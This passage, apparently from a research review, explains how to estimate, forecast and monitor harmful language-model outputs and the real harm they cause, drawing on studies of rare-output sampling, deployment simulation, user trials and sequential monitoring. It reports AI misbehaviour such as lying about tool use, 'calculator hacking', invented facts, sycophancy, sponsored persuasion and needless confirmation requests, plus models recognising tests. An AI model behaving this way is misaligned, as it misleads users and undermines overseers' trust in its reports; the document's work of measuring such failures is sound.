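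The tests of the method covered five open models and 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. The estimates from steered copies generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples and needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

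The main comparison left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 direct samples, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion.

Angell and colleagues also had another model write 25 paraphrases of nearly all the requests. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5 7B's probability was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the worst paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will see. The chatbot's owner would learn more from rough estimates on many differently worded emergencies than from precise estimates on a few.

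The method requires access to the model's weights. To compare an old model with a new one, the company should choose the steering settings separately for each, because settings that suit only one of the models could make it look as if harm had changed.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompt among many

A company may also want to know whether any of the next million prompts is likely to produce a catastrophic reply, given a test of only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in the test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that a reply shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

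ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p. They then assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts with a score above ψ follows a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts this line if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the highest score expected among n prompts.

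Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 2.25, then 1.69, then 1.27 at a million prompts. The riskiest of a million prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the riskiest prompt in a test of 1,000.

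The forecast assumes that the test prompts and the future prompts come from the same distribution. That assumption would fail if attackers adapted their prompts to the model's replies or if users found new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues didn't test either case.

They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast risk across sets of 10,000 to 90,000, with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful reply. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at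 least 3,000 on average.

A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among up to 500,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They expect the line to continue to millions or billions of prompts, but nobody has checked this.

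The chatbot's owner doesn't need such a forecast for wrong advice to wait, because the chatbot already gives it 20 times a day. A forecast would be more useful for a reply that must never happen, such as instructions for a lethal overdose. Because the forecasts have such large errors, a worrying one is a good reason to investigate, and it is still worth looking for such replies when the forecast is reassuring.

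### Replaying real conversations

The best source of realistic test prompts is what users have already sent. A team at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that resembles shadow testing with recorded conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
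2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list of known ones.
4. Write a fixed set of grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The study tracked 20 categories of content and behaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven categories cover disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate and encouraging emotional reliance, and nine cover behaviour such as inventing facts or lying about the use of tools. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

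The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The rate of some type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because the prompts had drawn no extremist content from any of the models and so couldn't show a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. This wider comparison is the fairer guide for a release decision, since a company learns which rates have changed substantially only after release.

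Many of the forecast rates were also close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates was 0.91. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because a few categories are always much more common than others.

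Replaying conversations also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. When asked to classify conversations as real use or tests, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

### Where the simulation fell short

For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how unlikely the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A test of whether it outperformed the GPT-5.2 rates gave a p-value of 0.657.

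| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

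The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly, but its failure to predict the rate of invented facts cancelled this out in the average score. Its predictions were closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

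The 92% is also weaker evidence of an advantage over the challenging prompts than it appears. The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 just before release. It then improved the simulation after release and registered new forecasts before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, it corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. The p-value for the comparison with the challenging prompts was 0.135 for the original forecasts, 0.006 for the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. So the forecasts registered before release were not significantly better than either alternative.

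To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any difference from its real failure rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, which isolated the effect of changed prompts. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

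The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that differed from the system serving real users. They have since fixed this, but they haven't yet reported a forecast for a new release that shows the fix is enough.

The chatbot's owner could run the same check before releasing the new model. It could have the old model replay its past emergency conversations and see whether the model gives wrong advice in 2% of them, as it does in use. If the rate in the replay is 1%, the company should fix the simulation before trusting its forecast for the new model.

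Simulation is harder for models that use tools, because a replayed search or file edit may not produce its original result. In a separate trial with coding agents, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool use. When a model was asked to pick out the real version, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

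The only evidence that the method can find new kinds of misbehaviour is one example. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. But the researchers only established this afterwards, and the behaviour was relatively common.

According to OpenAI, these experiments can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The old chatbot gives wrong advice at four times that rate, but a random sample of 200,000 conversations would still contain only about four examples. The company running the chatbot would do better to replay emergency conversations and reweight the result.

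### What outsiders can learn from public conversations

Few people outside an AI company can replay its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Most of these conversations are two to three years old. Across three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

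*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a broader analysis by two members of the team (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covers five OpenAI models and 19 categories. In it, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking in response to the WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use.

Sheahan and Carroll report prediction errors about 37 times larger for six categories related to tool use or multi-step tasks than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, so the two figures probably measure error differently. The weakness in these six categories isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample have at most two user messages.

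Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which helps show whether it knew a statement was false. When the judge couldn't see this reasoning, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty was roughly three times as large.

An outside auditor can therefore use public conversations to find conspicuous failures and roughly estimate how common they are in ordinary chat. An auditor with access to both versions of a model can also give them the same prompts and compare the results. For the health chatbot, 370 well-chosen emergency prompts would probably show that the harmful update had tripled the rate of wrong advice, and the auditor could run this test without data from the company.

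The auditor couldn't convert the result into harmful outputs per day without knowing how many users describe emergencies and how they word them. Estimates based on public conversations are too imprecise to use instead. They can be off by a factor of up to 11, so if the estimate is 2 per 100,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 22 per 100,000. The auditor couldn't use such an estimate to distinguish the old chatbot from the harmful update.

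Outsiders also can't check the accuracy of their own forecasts, because that requires the real rates. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found misaligned behaviour in replies to WildChat conversations. For the 11 models that also appeared in a separate ranking based on artificial test conversations, the two rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.97). But the judge was an OpenAI model, and some of the models it assessed were OpenAI's. Agreement between two tests also doesn't show that either predicts real use, and only OpenAI's models had real rates for comparison.

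AI companies could remove part of this obstacle without sharing any conversations. They could publish their forecast for each category before a model's release and the measured rate afterwards, along with the grading instructions and the number of conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust the companies' counts, but they could see how often the forecasts had been wrong and by how much.

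## From harmful outputs to harm suffered

A company can use tests and forecasts to predict how many harmful outputs its model will produce. To estimate how many people those outputs will hurt, it also has to know how many people read them, how many act on them, what those people would have done otherwise, and how bad the results are.

### From 60 replies to 6 delays, or 9

Suppose everyone reads the invented chatbot's reply, and 10% of the people it wrongly advises to wait delay seeking care because of that advice. The old model then causes 2 cases of delayed care a day, and the harmful update causes 6. If the update is also more convincing, so that 15% delay, it causes 9. Suppose also that one in 20 of these delays leads to a lasting injury that prompt care would have prevented.

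| Invented health chatbot | Old model | Harmful update | Harmful update, more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per day | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Share who delay care because of the reply | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Cases of delayed care per day | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Lasting injuries per year | 37 | 110 | 164 |

No count of harmful outputs can distinguish the last two columns.

The 10% covers only people whose behaviour the advice changed. Some people with emergency symptoms wait regardless of advice. Suppose 30% of users wait after the chatbot tells them to seek care, and 40% wait after it tells them not to. Of the 60 people who get wrong advice from the harmful update, 24 wait, but 18 of them would have waited anyway. The other 6 delays are the counterfactual harm, meaning the harm that would not have happened with correct advice. A company that followed up all 60 people and blamed the chatbot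 for every delay would overstate the harm fourfold.

A more convincing model can also do good. The harmful update still gives correct advice to 940 people a day. If its more convincing style reduced the share who ignore that advice from 30% to 29%, about 9 more people a day would seek care promptly. The total number who wait would fall from 302 a day to about 300, even though harmful outputs had tripled. But the people helped and the people harmed would be different, so the company shouldn't assume that the benefit to one group makes up for the harm to the other.

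Yu and colleagues work through a similar chain for copyright claims. They start with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests in a benchmark. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant attacks, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, and that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year. Multiplying these gives about 0.4 legal claims a year. At an average of $31,591 each, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to an order of magnitude of $10,000. The 1% covers all queries that resemble jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), not just those about copyrighted works, so the result is probably too high. But readers can see which assumptions matter and replace any for which they have a better figure.

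### When a proxy improves and patients die

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome, as blood pressure can stand in for strokes. Kaur adopts medicine's condition that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. For a decision about a new treatment or model, changes in the proxy have to predict changes in the outcome.

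The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991, is a well-known case where reducing a sign of risk didn't reduce deaths. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The trial randomly assigned survivors whose irregular beats had responded to such drugs in a preliminary phase to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 people on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

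Irregular heartbeats did predict death among untreated patients, but that didn't mean suppressing them with these drugs would save lives. A model update can likewise reduce harmful outputs without reducing harm, because it changes many things at once. An update that halves wrong advice might also make replies so long that fewer people reach the instruction to call an ambulance.

To validate the harm rate as a surrogate for delayed care, the chatbot's owner would need a series of updates. For each one, it would randomly assign users to the old or new model, then measure the change in both the harm rate and delayed care. After enough updates, it could check whether the change in the harm rate predicted the change in delayed care, including for updates it had left out of the calculation. It would have to repeat this if the users or the type of update changed.

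Rare harms are close to impossible to measure directly. The harmful update raises the share of emergency users who delay care from 30.2% to 30.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level, the company would need about 207,000 emergency users per model, or 415 days of the chatbot's traffic. About 830 extra people would delay care during the trial, and the company would have a single data point. Detecting the rise in harmful outputs takes only about 370 prompts per model. In practice, the company has to measure the steps between output and injury separately, multiply the results, and accept that the answer is an estimate.

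### Chains of proxies in safety benchmarks

Few safety benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that only 79 explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They call the usual result a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Designers choose a set of prompts to stand for an abstract idea of safety, then a number, such as a refusal rate, to stand for the model's behaviour on those prompts. Information can be lost at both steps. If a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm hasn't necessarily halved, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

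The review also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks with preset triggers, 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and say the exact counts are indicative.

An unvalidated benchmark might still track harm well, since the review shows only that hardly anyone has checked. But different benchmarks can't all be measuring a single general quality of safety. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Llama 3.1 8B scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but worst on R-Judge at recognising harmless records as harmless.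 Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between these two scores was 0.02. Even the study's outside measures, such as success at customer-service tasks, were stand-ins for real-world harm.

### Good answers that people can't use

People can get poor results from a model that does well on its own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

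When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, which was significantly worse than the control group. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

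GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full description, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant details. Participants also often left the model's correct suggestions out of their answers. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

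Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with these results, and conversations with simulated patients predicted them only weakly. The chatbot's owner should therefore be cautious about a 2% harm rate measured on complete, well-written emergency prompts. Replaying real conversations would test the chatbot on messages with missing details, but wouldn't show what people did with the replies. The trial is also limited because its models are now old and its participants were imagining their symptoms, so people with real chest pain might behave differently.

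### Changing the model can change what people do

The clearest evidence that a change in a model's behaviour can alter people's choices comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the researchers told the same models, in the same interface, to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. A company could make that change by editing its chatbot's system prompt.

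Only 22.3% of participants in the persuasion group reported noticing any bias. A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning reduced the share choosing sponsored books to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. But a changed choice isn't necessarily a harm. When participants were offered $1 instead of their book, those in the persuasion group kept the book about as often as the others did. After learning about the sponsorship, the share who kept it was about 5 percentage points lower.

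Sycophancy, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update, can also affect people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was set up to be either sycophantic or not. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, so user ratings would have favoured the version with the worse effect. The version of the study published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

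These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. Warning users may not help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,800 people, some of whom saw a warning above a sycophantic chatbot. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

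*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports a field experiment in which simple chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online, with no measurable change in those people's behaviour. The difference from the laboratory studies could be due to the real-world setting or to the people involved, and the experiment can't separate the two. The chatbot's owner therefore needs an uptake figure from people like its own users making a similar decision, rather than one from a study of book buyers.

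### Harm beyond what ordinary tools allow

When the worry is that a user will hurt others, the counterfactual is what that user could have done without the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it,

where people without the model can still use ordinary tools such as web search. They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-only condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers.

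*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a physical laboratory, without a model-only group. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other had both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

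Of the 77 people with the models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold uplift as an example of a safety concern. An uplift that large is very unlikely for these models and novices, but a doubling is still possible. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

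Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with the models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but Hong and colleagues added it after seeing how few people had finished. In one task, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, so the result may not hold for them.

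Tests on a computer can give very different results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a 2026 study of eight sets of on-screen biology tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A company that treated this result as a surrogate for laboratory success would have expected a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues observed. The two studies differed in more than the setting, so the gap can't be attributed to laboratory work alone.

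Researchers can't ethically ask people to build weapons, so they will always need proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a proxy if it explains, for instance, more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks that weren't used to fit the prediction. That threshold is low for a safety decision, since it allows almost 75% of the variation to go unexplained. They also propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using past trials to fit the relationship. This would save time, but it needs many more trials than anyone has run, and it could fail if the new model's abilities differ from those of earlier models.

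### Better paperwork, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured both the quality of care and what happened to patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (trained health workers who are not doctors) at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. It enrolled 9,691 patients.

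Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged the care better with the model, with 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, which favours the model, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The data are compatible with between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients with the model.

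This may be partly because clinicians often didn't follow the model's advice in full. The experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious type of alert, and rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. If they had been as selective about bad advice, they would also have prevented some harm, so we can't estimate injuries from a model's error rate without knowing who decides whether to act on its advice.

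No serious adverse event was attributed to the model, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish safety. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

### User trials, staged releases and incident records

A company can look for harm to people before release, during a gradual release, or in reports after the fact.

| | What it can detect | Time needed | Ethical cost |
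|---|---|---|---|
| User trial with imagined cases | Changes in understanding, choices and intentions | Weeks to months | Low, if researchers correct any bad advice afterwards |
| Staged release with outcome measures | Changes in real behaviour and common outcomes | Days for large effects, years for small ones | Some users get a model that may be worse |
| Incident records | Severe or unusual harms, including unexpected ones | Often months | People have already been hurt |

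A user trial is the best way to measure uptake. The chatbot's owner could never test wrong advice on people with real chest pain, but it could ask people to imagine symptoms, show them wrong advice in the old model's style or the new one's, and ask what they would do. If 40% would wait after reading the old style and 45% after the new one, about 1,500 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

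In a staged release, the company gives the new model to a random share of users and finds out what they did, for instance by contacting them later. This can't confirm that a small rise in harmful outputs is acceptable. If an update raised wrong advice by exactly the tolerance of 1 percentage point, only 0.1% more emergency users would delay care, and detecting that would take about 18 years of traffic. But a staged release can catch problems that a test of outputs would miss. If the new model's tone led 33% of correctly advised users to ignore the advice, instead of 30%, the company would probably detect this in about eight days with users split evenly between the models, provided it could learn what nearly all of them did. If the company is going to release the update anyway, starting with a small group also exposes fewer people than releasing it to everyone.

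Incident records include complaints, medical reports and lawsuits. They are most useful for identifying a cause when the harm is unusual. Doctors linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects in 1961 partly because the limb malformations it caused were otherwise very rare. Delayed care for chest pain is common, however, and the patient and doctor may both fail to connect it with a chatbot.

Suppose one in 100 of the delays that the chatbot causes leads to a report. The company would expect about 7 reports a year with the old model and 22 with the harmful update. It would need about five months of reports for an 80% chance of noticing the increase, and by then the update would have led about 600 more people to delay care. The count could also triple because a news story prompted more people to complain, or stay flat because most victims never learned what had gone wrong. A few well-documented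 reports can prove that a harm happens, but the company can't work out the rate from them unless it knows how many people used the model and what share of cases are reported.

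## Monitoring a deployed system for changes that matter

A release test compares two fixed models on prompts the company selected. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that after release, the prompts, users, retrieved documents and the model itself can all change. People also adapt their questions to earlier replies, so one exchange depends on those before it.

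Evidence of harm also arrives late. A safety classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone labels its results. Labeling may take days or weeks, according to Leong (2026) in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*.

The company will also check the data repeatedly. If nothing changed for 30 days, running an ordinary test at the 5% level on each day's new data would still give a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

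### Separating the prompts from the model

Suppose the hypothetical health chatbot's harmful outputs rise from 20 to 39 a day. Emergency prompts have risen from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 conversations, and the rate of wrong advice on them has risen from 2.0% to 2.6%.

| Harmful outputs per day, invented chatbot | Error rate 2.0% | Error rate 2.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 emergencies a day | 20 | 26 |
| 1,500 emergencies a day | 30 | 39 |

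The extra emergencies alone would add 10 harmful outputs a day, and the higher error rate alone would add 6. The remaining 3 occur because the higher error rate also applies to the extra emergencies.

This split may wrongly attribute the whole rise in the error rate to the model. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the chatbot gives wrong advice on 1% of chest-pain prompts and 11% of prompts about severe allergic reactions. If allergic reactions rose from 10% to 16% of emergencies, perhaps because of the season, the overall error rate would rise from 2.0% to 2.6% without any change to the model.

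To find out, the company can save a fixed set of emergency prompts and the system's replies on the day of release, then send the same prompts through the live system every week, by the same route as users' messages. Changes in users' messages can't affect the result, because the prompts stay the same. If the error rate on the fixed set has also risen to 2.6%, something in the system has changed, but if it is still 2.0%, the emergencies in users' messages have changed.

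A single replay needs about 3,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% level, if the two versions' failures overlap as much as in the earlier paired test. The company should also rescore some of the saved replies each time, because a change in their scores means the judge has changed.

The fixed set will gradually stop resembling real use, and its prompts may leak into training data. The company therefore also needs a fresh set, and should run both for a while before retiring the old one. If it has kept the old model, it can run that model on today's prompts to measure how much harder they have become.

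### Raising an alarm only when harm has risen

Many monitoring methods raise an alarm whenever incoming data look different, whether or not the difference matters. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test instead whether the average loss has risen by more than a tolerance. For the chatbot, the loss could be 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Their method has three steps:

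1. Before monitoring begins, label a sample of replies and calculate an upper bound on the original error rate.
2. As people label live replies, keep updating a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the company checks. This guarantee holds even if the labels arrive late or the prompts keep changing. But it requires the loss to have a maximum and the observations to be independent, so the company should avoid sampling several replies from one conversation.

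Suppose people labelled 10,000 emergency replies at the start and found 200 harmful ones. The upper bound on the original rate of harmful replies is about 2.3%, so with a tolerance of 1 percentage point the alarm line is about 3.3%. If the rate jumped to 6% as soon as monitoring began, a test with well-chosen bets would typically raise an alarm after about 390 labels, or four days at 100 labels a day. If the rate rose only to 4%, the test would need about 4,700 labels, or nearly seven weeks.

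Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a network they had trained to read clean handwritten digits. They altered the images in several ways, including blurring them and drawing zigzags over them. Only shifting the digit, the alteration that looks mildest to people, consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10% tolerance. In a separate test on photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently did more damage than the tolerance allowed. A monitor that detected any change in the images could have raised an alarm for all of these alterations.

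Because the method averages over the whole period since the start, it is slow to detect a late change. If the chatbot ran for 100 days at 2% and then jumped to 6%, the average would take another 47 days to reach the alarm line, even with every reply labelled. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the company starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any test reaches its alarm line. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but the company can control how often they happen.

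*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) analyses this trade-off. Its main method calculates one interval by working forwards through the data and another by working backwards from the latest observation. It declares a change when the two intervals no longer overlap. If each has an error rate of α, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/(2α) steps. An α of 0.001 guarantees an average of only 500 steps, which is five days if the chatbot's owner checks after each of 100 daily labels. To guarantee an average of at least a year, the owner would need an α of about 0.000014, and real changes would take longer to detect.

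### Monitoring with few labels or none

Labelling 100 emergency replies a day is expensive, so researchers have looked for alternatives. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate how large the first model's error will be on each input. The estimates can be inaccurate as long as they are usually higher for worse errors. The researchers use labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, such as 20%. After deployment, the method tracks how many estimates exceed the cut-off, subtracts the rate of false flags found earlier, and applies the same kind of alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

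The limit on false alarms still holds only if false flags don't become more common after deployment, and checking that requires labels. Suppose the chatbot's judge catches 90% of harmful replies, and a new writing style raises its false-flag rate on emergency prompts from 0.1% to 2%. The share of flagged replies would double from 1.9% to 3.8% with no change in harm. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed harm, so if the new style made the judge miss more harmful replies, a real increase might never raise an alarm.

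Amoukou and colleagues tested the method mostly on tables of data, such as house prices and credit records, and on some images, but not on language models. It detected 83% of the harmful artificial shifts in four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. Feeding the estimated errors into the earlier method detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On US census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, the new method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. An operator could reasonably investigate every alarm from such a monitor, but the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

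A few labels remove the untestable assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a model judge score many replies and people label a few, then use the labels to correct the judge:

estimated rate = judge's rate on unlabelled replies + (human rate − judge's rate) on labelled replies.

Suppose the judge flags 3.8% of the chatbot's unlabelled emergency replies. On a labelled sample, it flags 3.7%, while people find 2.0% harmful. The estimated share of harmful replies is then 3.8 + (2.0 − 3.7), or 2.1%, which removes almost all the effect of the judge's false flags on the new style. A poor judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, and the method can use past data to set how much weight to give the judge.

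The limit on false alarms holds regardless of the judge's quality, but only if the labelled replies at every step are a fresh random sample of current traffic. Replies chosen because users complained about them, for example, would not meet this condition.

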